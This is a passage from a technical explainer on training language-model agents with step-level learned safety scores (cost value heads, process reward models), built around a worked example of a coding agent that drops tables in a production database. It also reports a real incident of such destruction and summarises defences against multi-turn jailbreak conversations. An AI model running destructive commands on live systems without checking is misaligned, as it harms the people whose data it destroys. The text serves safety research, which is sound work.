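# Step-level learned safety scores as dense reward in training language-model agents

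## One harm label for many tool calls

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to read files, run commands or query a database. It uses each result to decide what to do next. An episode is one complete run, from the instruction to the final message or a cut-off. A turn is one model output (its reasoning plus a tool call or reply) together with the observation that comes back. Developers improve such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a training algorithm makes outputs that led to good results more likely and outputs that led to bad results less likely.

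An episode usually gets a single harm label after it ends. A human reviewer, an automatic test or another model sets the label to 1 if the episode caused harm and 0 otherwise. The agent may have made dozens of tool calls by then, and the label doesn't show which one was harmful. Step scores are learned numbers that rate the safety of one turn or tool call, and they are meant to fill that gap. Most come from one of two kinds of model. A cost value head is a small output layer on a language model that predicts future harm from the current point. A process reward model scores each step of an episode, while an ordinary reward model scores only the whole episode. Researchers call step scores a dense reward because they supply a signal at every turn, whereas a single end label is a sparse reward.

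The harm can be quite ordinary. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer reported that in July 2026 a Claude Opus 5 coding agent ran a database command with the live database's address instead of a disposable one's, which dropped all 22 tables.

### A coding agent with five turns

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up the database of a web application. In five turns, the agent lists the files, reads the README, connects to a database, runs a migration (a file of commands that changes a database's structure) that drops a table, and reports back.

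Two of them carry risk. At turn 3 the agent uses the default connection with probability 0.5, and otherwise one whose name marks it as staging, a test copy with nothing of value to lose. The default connection turns out to be production, the live database with real customers' data, one time in three. When the tool result shows that it is production, the agent still runs the migration unchecked with probability 0.6, which destroys data. Otherwise it stops to check and no harm follows.

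The probabilities are arbitrary, but the pattern is realistic. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) traces most data loss caused by agents to a few commands that change a database's structure. The post comes from Prisma, which makes database tools, and promotes a version without the worst of these commands, so it is better evidence of how agents lose data than of how often they do.

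### The episode as a decision process

Reinforcement learning treats a run like this as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, describe language agents this way, with natural-language outputs as the actions. The state is usually the whole text so far rather than a single tool result, because what the agent should do at turn 4 may depend on a warning it read at turn 2. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, condition the agent on the full history of observations and count the reasoning and the executable action together as one action.

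If $s_t$ is the text history before turn $t$, $a_t$ the model's output and $o_t$ the tool result, the next state is simply the longer text:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The agent controls $a_t$, and $o_t$ is random given what the text contains. In the example, the developer may know whether the default connection is production, but the agent cannot tell from the file list and the README, so for the agent the chance is one in three. A README that said more about the connection would change that probability.

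The policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the probability that the current model produces output $a_t$ after history $s_t$. In the example, the policy chooses the default connection at turn 3 with probability 0.5, and the unchecked migration with probability 0.6 once production has shown up. Training changes these two probabilities but cannot change the one-in-three chance.

The reward $r_t$ is what the agent earns at turn $t$ for the task, and the cost $c_t$ is the numerical penalty for harm. It pays to hold the two apart, because an agent that drops a live table may well have finished the job it was asked to do. With only a harm label $h$ to go on, the cost is zero at every turn except the last one, $T$:

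$$c_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad c_T = h$$

The return is the sum of everything still to come, with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later amounts. For cost it reads

$$C_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l c_{t+l}$$

Jiang and colleagues note that training on a single end-of-episode reward typically sets $\gamma = 1$. Scoring harm gives another reason to do so, because a discount of 0.99 per turn would shrink a harm 50 turns ahead to about 0.61 of its size, and an agent would look safer merely for doing its damage late.

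### What each turn adds to the risk

The value of a state is the return that the current policy can expect from there. For a single 0-or-1 cost without discount, the cost value is the probability of harm:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,C_t \mid s_t\,] = P(h = 1 \mid s_t)$$

The values in the example are easiest to work out backwards. After the migration has run on production, harm is certain, so the cost value is 1. One step earlier, when the tool result has just revealed production, the agent will run the migration with probability 0.6, so the value is 0.6. Before that result, when the agent has chosen the default connection but does not yet know whether it leads to production, the value is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.2$. At the start of the episode, the agent has an even chance of choosing that connection, so the value is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Listing the files and reading the README leave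 the value at 0.1 because neither changes the odds of what follows.

The 0.2 belongs to a state together with an action, and the usual symbol for such a quantity is $Q(s_t, a_t)$. Subtracting the value of the state gives the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average action at that point:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

A positive cost advantage means that an action raises the expected cost. Choosing the default connection has a cost advantage of $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, and choosing staging has one of $-0.1$. Running the migration on production has a cost advantage of $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and stopping to check has one of $-0.6$.

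In an episode that ends in harm, the risk rises by 0.9, from 0.1 to 1. The choice of connection adds 0.1 and the migration adds 0.4. The remaining 0.4 is due to chance. It is the jump from 0.2 to 0.6 when the default connection turns out to be production, and no change in the policy at turn 3 could have changed which database that connection pointed to. A training signal that penalizes the agent for the full 0.9 therefore penalizes it partly for bad luck.

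These figures also depend on the agent's current policy. If the agent learned to always check before touching production, the default connection would carry no risk and its cost advantage would drop to zero, even though the text of turn 3 would be identical.

### Learning the values from episodes

In a real training run nobody knows the probabilities, and the values have to come from data. A Monte Carlo estimate uses only how complete episodes ended. Its target for every state in a harmful episode is 1 and for every state in a harmless one 0, and a model that fits enough of these targets will settle near the true probabilities:

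$$V(s_t) \leftarrow C_t$$

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, uses the prediction at the next state instead:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow c_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

In the harmful episode the TD target for the state before turn 3 is 0.6, the value of standing in front of a production database. Training a prediction towards a target that contains the model's own later predictions is called bootstrapping. The gap between the target and the present prediction is the TD residual,

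$$\delta_t = c_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and it doubles as an estimate of the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that with the correct value function the residual equals the advantage on average, and that with a wrong one it biases the policy update.

The residual at turn 3 of the harmful episode is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, which combines the effect of the choice of connection with bad luck. The default connection is production one time in three, giving a residual of 0.5, and something harmless two times in three, giving $-0.1$. Over many episodes the luck cancels, and the average residual is 0.1, which equals the advantage of the choice.

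| Turn | Event in the harmful episode | Cost value before | Cost value after | Rise | Blame from the end label, baseline 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Reads the README | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Connects by default; it is production | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 (0.1 choice, 0.4 chance) | 0.9 |
| 4 | Runs the migration | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Reports | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

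Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, is a way of mixing the two kinds of estimate. It adds up the residuals from the current turn onwards and gives the later ones less weight, with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the weight falls off:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ each turn keeps only its own residual, and the five turns of the harmful episode get 0, 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum equals the Monte Carlo return minus the value, and the turns get 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0. At $\lambda = 0.95$ they get roughly 0.79, 0.84, 0.88, 0.4 and 0, so in a five-turn episode a high $\lambda$ puts most of the blame back on the first two turns.

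At $\lambda = 1$, the estimate introduces no bias no matter how inaccurate the value function is, but a high $\lambda$ makes the estimate noisier. Schulman and colleagues (2015) consider bias more dangerous than noise, because more data reduces noise, whereas a biased estimate can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. However, it is hard to get more data on harmful episodes.

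### Equal blame

Two algorithms dominate this kind of training, and they differ in where the baseline comes from. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, computes advantages with a learned value model, commonly through GAE. It then compares the new policy with the one that generated the data, through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and maximises

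$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipping removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The version without clipping or penalty averaged $-0.39$ because of a very poor result on one task.

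GRPO does away with the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that proposed it, points out that PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that when only the last token of an output earns a reward, a value function that is accurate at every token may be hard to train. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores each with one number $R_i$, and compares each with the group:

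$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$. Every token of output $i$ gets the same advantage.

(In both formulas the advantage is one to be maximised, so a cost enters with a minus sign. The figures here keep the positive sign and read as blame.)

Suppose GRPO samples ten runs of the database task and one of them does harm. The group's mean cost is 0.1, and every turn of the harmful run gets a blame of $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, or 3 after division by the standard deviation of 0.3. The update therefore discourages listing the files, reading the README and writing the final report with the same weight as running the migration. If the agent admitted in that report that it had lost the table, the update discourages the admission as well.

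Working out which of many actions deserves the credit or blame for a much later result is called the credit assignment problem.

Equal blame is correct on average, but it takes many episodes to average out the noise. Turn 1 gets 0.9 in the one episode in ten that ends in harm and $-0.1$ in the other nine, which averages to the correct value of zero. Choosing the default connection gets 0.9 in the 20% of its episodes that end in harm and $-0.1$ in the rest, which averages to the correct 0.1. But the end label after a default connection has a standard deviation of 0.4, four times that effect, so it takes about 64 such episodes before an advantage of 0.1 is two standard errors above zero. TD residuals with the correct values need about 32, because they leave out the variation from what the agent does at turn 4. A score that gave the correct 0.2 directly would need none. Real episodes have many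 consequential choices, and each later one adds noise to the label.

A single harm label also assigns credit badly in a near miss. Suppose the agent connects to production by default, sees what it has done, and stops. The harm label is 0, so with the baseline of 0.1 all five turns receive a credit of 0.1, including the careless connection. The cost values instead rise by 0.5 at turn 3 and fall by 0.6 at turn 4. These changes also sum to $-0.1$, the label minus the baseline, but they give the credit to the decision to stop.

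Measurements from agent training are consistent with this, although they concern task success, not harm. Jiang and colleagues observe that GRPO's group mean in effect estimates the value at the start of the episode, and that GRPO reuses this estimate at every later turn. They prove that the extra variance from a poor baseline grows with the square of its distance from the best one, which they approximate with the value of the current state. In the database example, that distance is zero at turn 1 and 0.5 at turn 4, where the agent faces production and GRPO still subtracts 0.1. In their experiment with a multi-turn search agent, the mismatch grew as they allowed more turns. They argue that in extreme cases the fixed baseline can give a noisier update than no baseline. They also report that GRPO tends to become unstable in long interactions, and that its reward sometimes collapses suddenly,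 while PPO is steadier but learns more slowly because its value model has to warm up first. Liu and colleagues also attribute noisy learning and limited gains on agent tasks to the use of a single outcome reward.

### When harm is rare

A reasonably well-behaved agent should cause serious harm in far fewer than one episode in ten, and the end label becomes less useful as harm becomes rarer.

Take a rate of one in 1,000 and a training batch of 256 independent episodes. The probability that the batch contains no harmful episode is

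$$0.999^{256} \approx 0.77$$

In about 77% of batches, then, every episode has the same harm label, so every label's difference from the mean is zero and the update depends on the task reward alone. If the 256 episodes are eight runs each of 32 prompts, a batch with one harmful episode gives GRPO a harm signal in only one of the 32 groups. A batch would need about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful episode.

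The database example reaches this rate if the default connection is production one time in 300 and nothing else changes. The cost value is then 0.001 at the start, 0.002 after the agent chooses the default connection, 0.6 once the connection turns out to be production, and 1 after the migration. Over a harmful episode it rises by 0.999, with 0.001 due to the choice of connection, 0.598 to chance, and 0.4 to the migration. The end label still assigns 0.999 to each of the five turns.

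Detecting the default connection's tiny disadvantage from end labels, at the same two standard errors as before, would now take about 8,000 episodes that used that connection, or some 16,000 episodes in all. That is more than 60 batches, and the policy changes after each one, so the early episodes would come from an outdated policy. This may matter little, since a risk of 0.002 is small. But the decision at turn 4 is as dangerous as before, with 0.4 of blame for going ahead and 0.6 of credit for stopping, and the agent now faces it only once in 600 episodes. In 3,000 episodes, it would face that decision about five times, causing harm in three and stopping in two.

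The end label records those two near misses as ordinary harmless runs. A step score could use them if it estimated the risk at about 0.6 when the agent faces a production database. That figure follows from known probabilities in the worked example, but in training it would have to come from three harmful episodes and two harmless ones, or from similar situations in other tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that the same state hardly ever occurs twice in open-ended text.

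## Cost value heads trained by temporal differences

In the database example, the probability of harm rises to 0.6 when the agent finds that it has reached production. A cost value head must learn such probabilities from labelled episodes alone. At every token, a language model turns the text so far into a vector of a few thousand numbers, from which the head predicts future cost. The head is too small to compute much itself, so the vector must already contain the information that indicates danger.

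### From finished episodes to a score per turn

The developer first runs the agent on many tasks and saves the full text of each episode, marking where each turn begins. The episodes should come from the current agent or a recent version, because a cost value predicts what the current policy will go on to do. Each episode's harm label becomes the cost of its last turn.

The training program next computes a target for each turn and adjusts the head to bring its predictions closer to the targets, usually by reducing the squared difference. When a target contains the head's own prediction for the next turn, the program treats that prediction as a fixed number during the update. Otherwise, the update could also reduce the difference by moving the later prediction towards the earlier one, even though the later one uses more information.

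After training, the program runs the head over an episode to get one value before each turn. The step score is the difference between successive values.

### Three targets for turn 3

Write $\hat V(s_t)$ for the head's prediction before turn $t$. With a single harm label at the last turn $T$, the one-step TD target and the Monte Carlo target are

$$y_t^{\text{TD}} = c_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}), \qquad y_t^{\text{MC}} = \gamma^{T-t} h$$

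The lambda-return mixes the two. The program computes it backwards from the end of the episode, starting with $y_T^{\lambda} = c_T$:

$$y_t^{\lambda} = c_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\hat V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, y_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big]$$

The lambda-return is the TD target at $\lambda = 0$ and the Monte Carlo target at $\lambda = 1$. It equals the current prediction plus the GAE estimate, so a program that has computed GAE for the policy update can get the lambda-return with one addition.

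Suppose a head is partly wrong. In the harmful episode, it correctly predicts 0.1 before each of the first three turns. Before turn 4, with production on the screen, it predicts 0.3 where the true value is 0.6. Before turn 5, with the table already gone, it predicts 0.9 instead of 1. It correctly predicts 0 on every harmless branch. There is no discount.

The TD target for turn 3 is $0 + 0.3 = 0.3$, and the Monte Carlo target is 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the lambda-return targets are 1 at turn 5, $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.95$ at turn 4, and $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.95 \approx 0.63$ at turn 3. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the turn 3 target is 0.96.

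All of these are far above the true value of 0.1, as expected in an episode that went badly. The head learns the average over all episodes. From the start of turn 3, the agent reaches production in one episode in six and destroys data in one in ten.

| Target for turn 3 | In the harmful episode | Average over all episodes (true value 0.1) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.11 |
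| Lambda-return, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.63 | 0.073 | 0.19 |
| Lambda-return, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.96 | 0.097 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.30 |

The TD target averages half the true risk because the head's error about turn 4 enters the target for turn 3. Its standard deviation is much lower than Monte Carlo's, partly because of the same error. With a correct head, the TD target would average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.22, still about a quarter below Monte Carlo's.

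More training corrects the mistake. The TD target for turn 4 in front of production averages $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, so after a round of fitting, the prediction there moves from 0.3 towards 0.54, and the average target for turn 3 then moves towards 0.09. Information from the label moves back one turn per round. A head that started at zero everywhere would need about 50 rounds to carry the label from the last turn of a 50-turn episode to the first, if each round fitted its targets exactly, and the agent keeps changing during those rounds. A higher $\lambda$ carries the label back faster but adds the noise shown in the last column.

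The partly wrong head's TD residuals for the five turns are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, while the correct ones are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Both sets add up to 0.9, the label minus the value before turn 1, so an error in the middle of an episode moves blame between turns without changing the total. Here it assigns too much blame to the migration and 0.1 to the final report, where the agent did nothing wrong.

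### Where the head sits and what it predicts

Putting the cost value head on the policy takes the least compute, because a single pass through the model produces both the next output and the value. However, two training signals then change the same weights. Fitting the head alters the representation that the policy uses to generate its output, and each policy update alters the vectors that the head takes as input. A developer can stop the head's training signal at the shared weights, which protects the policy, but the head's input still changes as the policy trains.

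Separate networks avoid this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses one network each for the policy, the reward value and the cost value. *DeepSeekMath* describes PPO's value model as about the size of the policy, so adding a separate cost critic when training a language model would mean holding three large models in memory.

A small head on a frozen language model takes the least compute to train. The same text always yields the same vector, so each vector needs to be computed only once, and a linear head on a vector of 4,096 numbers has only 4,097 parameters. However, the head can use only what the frozen model represents at that point in the text. If the vector doesn't distinguish a staging address from a production address, training the head can't add that distinction.

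The output usually passes through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a single 0-or-1 cost, all the targets above lie in this range, so the developer can replace squared error with cross-entropy, the standard loss for probabilities. This matters when harm is rare. Suppose the true risk is 0.01 and the head predicts 0.001. Squared error penalizes this tenfold underestimate exactly as much as a prediction of 0.5 for a true risk of 0.509. Cross-entropy penalizes the tenfold underestimate nearly 90 times as much as the other error.

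A sigmoid no longer fits if several turns can each incur a cost, because the sum may exceed 1. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, solved this for an agent that navigates a grid. Their TD target multiplies the probability that the present step is safe by the predicted probability that the remaining steps are safe, and so never leaves the range. Rewritten for harm without a discount, the target becomes

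$$y_t = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\hat V(s_{t+1})$$

where $c_t$ is the probability that turn $t$ itself does harm. This form suits an agent with a checker that can recognise some harms as they happen.

Most designs also keep a separate head for task reward, so that success on the task cannot hide the damage. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, has a critic with one head for the task and one each for graph edges, latency and tokens. According to the paper, this improves credit assignment and lets an operator rebalance accuracy and resource use without retraining. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) defines a cost value for each constraint, which for an agent could mean one head for data loss and another for leaks. Each head would then have even fewer harmful episodes to learn from.

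### Tokens, turns and the discount

A head can produce a value at every token or once per turn. The value just after a tool result is $V(s_t)$, the risk before the agent decides anything. The value after the agent has written its next call, but before the call runs, is $Q(s_t, a_t)$, which is 0.2 for the default connection in the database example. Values at every token can in principle show where in its reasoning the agent settled on a dangerous plan. But they also turn a 50-step episode into one of several thousand steps, and a discount factor suited to 50 steps fails at that length.

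With a discount of 0.99 per turn, a harm 50 turns away keeps 0.61 of its size. With a discount of 0.99 per token and 100 tokens per turn, the same harm is 5,000 steps away and keeps only $0.99^{5000}$, or about $10^{-22}$. A head trained on such targets learns to predict values near zero for almost the whole episode. Even in the short database example, if the end label comes 400 tokens after the agent sees that the database is in production, the correct value of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.01.

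A per-token discount of 0.9999 would keep 0.61 of a harm's value over 5,000 tokens, but the size of the harm would still depend on the amount of text in between. The same deletion would count for less if a tool printed a long log before it. Setting $\gamma = 1$ avoids both problems, and the sum stays finite because episodes end at a turn limit.

The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on whether it is applied per turn or per token. With $\lambda = 0.95$ per turn, a label five turns away keeps 77% of its weight in the estimate, which is close to Monte Carlo. If the same value is applied per token, the weight falls below 1% within 100 tokens, and the head learns almost entirely from its own predictions. Two projects that both report $\lambda = 0.95$ may therefore be using very different methods.

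### From Safe RLHF to critics that steer generation

The separation of cost from reward in language models dates to Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), which fine-tunes a chat model for helpfulness while a separate cost model scores harmfulness. An adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier, balances the two. Each episode is one prompt and one response. The cost model rates existing text, whereas a cost value predicts the harm still to come. The difference is small for a single short response, but over many tool calls, predicting later harm becomes most of the difficulty.

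*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the Safe RLHF cost model to train a critic with two heads. The method, InferenceGuard, filters the language model's output without changing its weights. Each response starts with a safety budget of 10, and the program subtracts the cost of each token. One head predicts whether any budget will remain at the end, so its output is one minus a cost value that counts using up the budget as harm. The other head predicts the finished response's task cost, which is the negative of a helpfulness score.

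The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters and reads the frozen model's hidden states and attention cache. For training data, Ji and colleagues sampled five responses to each training prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF, a benchmark with 37,400 training samples. They trained the safety head with cross-entropy and the task head with squared error.

Both heads use Monte Carlo targets. Ji and colleagues reject TD because Monte Carlo keeps the quality and safety signals separate, where TD would combine them, and lets a developer change the penalty for unsafe responses without retraining the critic. These objections apply to bootstrapping a single value that already contains the penalty, but not to a TD-trained cost head, since two heads with two TD targets would keep the signals just as separate. The discount of 0.999 per token also suits short responses. It keeps 88% of a cost 128 tokens away, but would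 keep only 0.7% over 5,000 tokens.

During generation, InferenceGuard extends a response in blocks of 32 tokens, samples 128 candidates and keeps the best quarter. It heavily penalizes a candidate if the safety head estimates its chance of ending within budget at 0.5 or less. Without InferenceGuard, 29.47% of responses from Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, stayed within budget. This rose to 88.14% with a version of InferenceGuard that has no critic and queries the cost model directly during the search, and to 91.04% with the critic. For the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3, the corresponding figures were 75.89%, 99.7% and 100%.

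The critic adds at most three points, and most of the improvement comes from the search. The search takes 71 seconds per response on Alpaca, compared with 1.1 for the plain model. The same cost model supplied the training signal, guided the search and graded the results, so the safety rates measure agreement with that model. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that costs are never negative, yet several reported average costs are below zero. All of these results concern harmful text in single responses.

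*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) applies temporal-difference (TD) learning to conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns. At each turn, a frozen model writes five guesses about what the user wants, and a critic scores each guess by its expected future reward. The program samples one guess, favouring higher scores. The model then writes five candidate replies based on that guess, and a token-level critic helps choose among them.

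The critic is a head on the last hidden layer of the frozen model. The main text describes it as linear, while the appendix gives two layers with 2,048 units between them. It learns from one-step TD targets over dialogue turns, with a discount of 0.99. The reward at each turn is the sum of a helpfulness score from a language-model judge and a harmlessness score from a guard model, each 0 or 1. For a well-meaning user, a safe but useless reply and a helpful but unsafe one both get a reward of 1, so the learned value doesn't give a probability of harm.

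A robust variant adds another TD-trained head, whose reward is the margin between a guess and the worst guess of the same turn. The program computes the token-level critic's reward by masking, which means removing one or two tokens from a reply and measuring how much the reward changes. In an experiment on medical conversations, masking worked better than dividing the reward equally among tokens or favouring later tokens.

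The training data came from simulated conversations in which another model pursued a goal taken from a safety dataset, for example by starting with innocent health questions. Belaire and colleagues trained on 500 episodes, which they count as 50,000 state-action pairs, in about six hours on two GPUs. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, the robust variant refused 62.5% to 69.0% of attacks across four datasets and completed 90% to 95% of benign requests on the three that contain them. A version of Zephyr that other researchers had trained against attacks refused slightly more attacks on the medical dataset, 65.0% against 62.5%, but completed only 80% of benign requests there. It refused 26.2% of attacks on HarmBench, a set of openly harmful prompts.

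The clearest evidence for the critic comes from a transfer test that compares the same model with and without it. GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the text, and the Zephyr-based critic only chose among its candidates. On the medical dataset, the share of attacks refused rose from 45.9% without the critic to 58.1% with the plain critic and 75.5% with the robust one, while completion of benign requests fell from 99.0% to about 96%. The tables compare the method with other defences but not with the same critic trained on Monte Carlo targets, so the gains cannot be attributed to TD in particular.

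Both projects estimate the future of the unsteered model. Belaire and colleagues, for example, sample the next turn's guess in the TD target from the frozen model, not from the distribution that the critic produces. That is accurate enough for a filter on a fixed model, but a policy in training would change after every update, so its critic would have to be updated too. Both projects use their critics to choose among outputs at inference time, not as a training reward, and leave the language model unchanged. Belaire and colleagues mention training a policy with their critic only as a possible use.

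### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published paper appears to have used temporal differences to train a harm critic on multi-turn tool use and then trained the policy on that critic, though researchers have built the parts separately.

The closest match for language models is *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), which trains a 7-billion-parameter coding model with PPO. At each turn the model either asks a clarifying question, which a simulated user answers, or submits code, which ends the episode. The training program computes separate GAE streams for the reward, the number of questions and the number of turns, and combines them in the policy update. Its costs are budgets, like those in *CLAUSE*. A program can count questions or tokens as they occur, and they occur in almost every episode, so neither project shows whether a critic can learn from a rare label that arrives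 at the end of an episode.

Outside language models, Ascari and colleagues train a grid-navigation policy with a TD-trained safety critic. The agent chooses among four manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection on the left, and the critic estimates the probability that each will finish safely. The program lowers the odds that the agent picks the risky ones while PPO trains it. On the larger of two maps, averaged over ten runs, a critic trained in advance brought safety violations close to zero. A critic trained alongside the policy cut them by 87% compared with PPO without the safety critic, and by 83% compared with a version that penalized cost through a Lagrange multiplier.

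These results do concern harm, though only in a grid world, but the critic had two advantages that a tool-using agent would lack. First, it learned from a safety probability at every step, which rules computed from noise-free sensors, and never from a single label at the end. Second, the manoeuvres were fixed in advance, so their safety didn't depend on the policy that chose among them, and data from any earlier policy remained valid.

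Researchers who train tool-using agents for safety have mostly not used a critic. *RUBAS* (2026) uses a rubric to give each whole trajectory one score, and it limits episodes to four turns, so a per-turn signal would add little. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also rewards whole trajectories, and it cites the fact that GRPO needs no learned critic as one reason for choosing it.

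## Step labels estimated from how episodes end

A process reward model learns to score single turns from training data in which every turn has a label. Human annotators are too slow and expensive for long episodes, so researchers estimate the labels from how complete episodes end. A cost value head learns from the same information, but a process reward model is usually a full-size model that developers train first and then leave unchanged. Most work on estimating step labels concerns task success, often in mathematics, where a step is a passage of reasoning and the outcome is a right or wrong final answer.

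### Replaying from every turn

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels a step by replaying from it. A language model receives the solution up to that step and finishes it $N$ times, and a program compares the final answers with the correct one. If $k$ replays succeed, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

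The method works fairly well in mathematics. *SPARE* (2025) reports that replay labels agree with human step labels about 85% of the time on GSM8K school maths problems, although its own check covered only 30 of them. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) applies the soft label to language-model agents, sampling several complete continuations from each partial episode under the agent's own policy. The average of their outcomes estimates the probability of success from that point. With harm labels, the same average would estimate the cost value.

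Each replay needs an outcome label, so harm labels would have to come from a program. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, has a suitable detector. After every action, it checks for forbidden events, and a single one marks the whole episode as unsafe.

The larger difficulty is that harm is rare. With 16 replays from a turn whose true risk is 1%, the standard error of the soft label is

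$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{16}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points, two and a half times the risk itself. In 85% of cases no replay does any harm and the label is 0. In the rest, the label is at least 6.25%, because one replay in 16 is the smallest nonzero share. To bring the standard error down to a quarter of the risk, a developer would need about 1,600 replays from that turn, and as many again from each other turn.

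Replaying a mathematical solution requires only its text. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that process reward methods for reasoning assume deterministic, non-interactive text. Replaying an agent's episode from a given turn also requires a copy of the files, the database and any other system as they stood at that turn, and a developer can't copy a live payment service or a customer's inbox.

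Copying the environment also fixes facts that the agent doesn't know. In the database example, the default connection is production one time in three. If it is production in the copied environment, it is production in every replay, so replays from the start of the episode would give a risk estimate of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. In the other two thirds of environments, the estimate would be 0. A process reward model trained on many such tasks can still learn the correct average of 0.1, because the text looks the same in all of them, but the label for any single turn reflects information that the agent never had.

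*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists further weaknesses of replay labels in mathematics. Labels for early steps are less accurate, a random replay can reach the right answer through invalid steps, and generating all the replays takes a lot of compute. Harm labels can similarly miss an unsafe step, as when an agent runs an unchecked migration and gets a clean label because the database happened to be a test copy.

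### When one bad replay decides the label

Many projects use the hard label. *Athena* (2025) uses it because a yes-or-no label lets a developer train the process reward model with the standard language-model loss. It also warns that the label depends on the number of replays, the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model that completes the solution.

The hard rule makes sense in mathematics because few completions recover from a fatal error, so one success is good evidence that the step was sound. The equivalent rule for harm would mark a turn as harmful if any replay from it did harm. Almost any turn from which an agent still has access to tools could lead to harm, so the label would depend mostly on how many replays the developer ran. With 16 replays, a turn with a 5% risk gets the harmful label with probability $1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$. The probability would be 5% with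 one replay and 99% with 100.

| True risk after the turn | Standard error of the soft label, 16 replays | Chance that at least one of 16 replays does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 points | 2% |
| 1% | 2.5 points | 15% |
| 5% | 5.4 points | 56% |
| 10% | 7.5 points | 81% |
| 20% | 10 points | 97% |
| 60% | 12 points | over 99.9% |

The last three rows correspond to the database example if each replay draws a new environment. Reading the README leaves the risk at 10% and is labeled harmful 81% of the time. Choosing the default connection is labeled harmful 97% of the time, so the labels barely separate a risky choice from a neutral one.

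Reversing the rule doesn't help. If a turn counts as safe whenever at least one replay ends without harm, a turn where the agent faces the production database with a 60% risk of harm is labeled safe 99.97% of the time. The reversed rule identifies only damage that the agent can't undo, such as the dropped table.

That can still be useful for finding the point of no return in an episode that ended badly, and binary search can find it without replaying from every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses this method to find the first error in a solution. The program runs several replays from the middle step. If none succeeds, the error is probably in the first half, and otherwise the program searches the second half. For harm, the program would check whether every replay from the midpoint ends in harm, and a 50-turn episode would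 need about six midpoints instead of 50. But binary search works only if things stay wrong once they have gone wrong. Dropping a table meets this condition, but the risk in a near miss rises and then falls again, so the search can't find the careless connection that the agent later corrected.

### Labels from ordinary episodes

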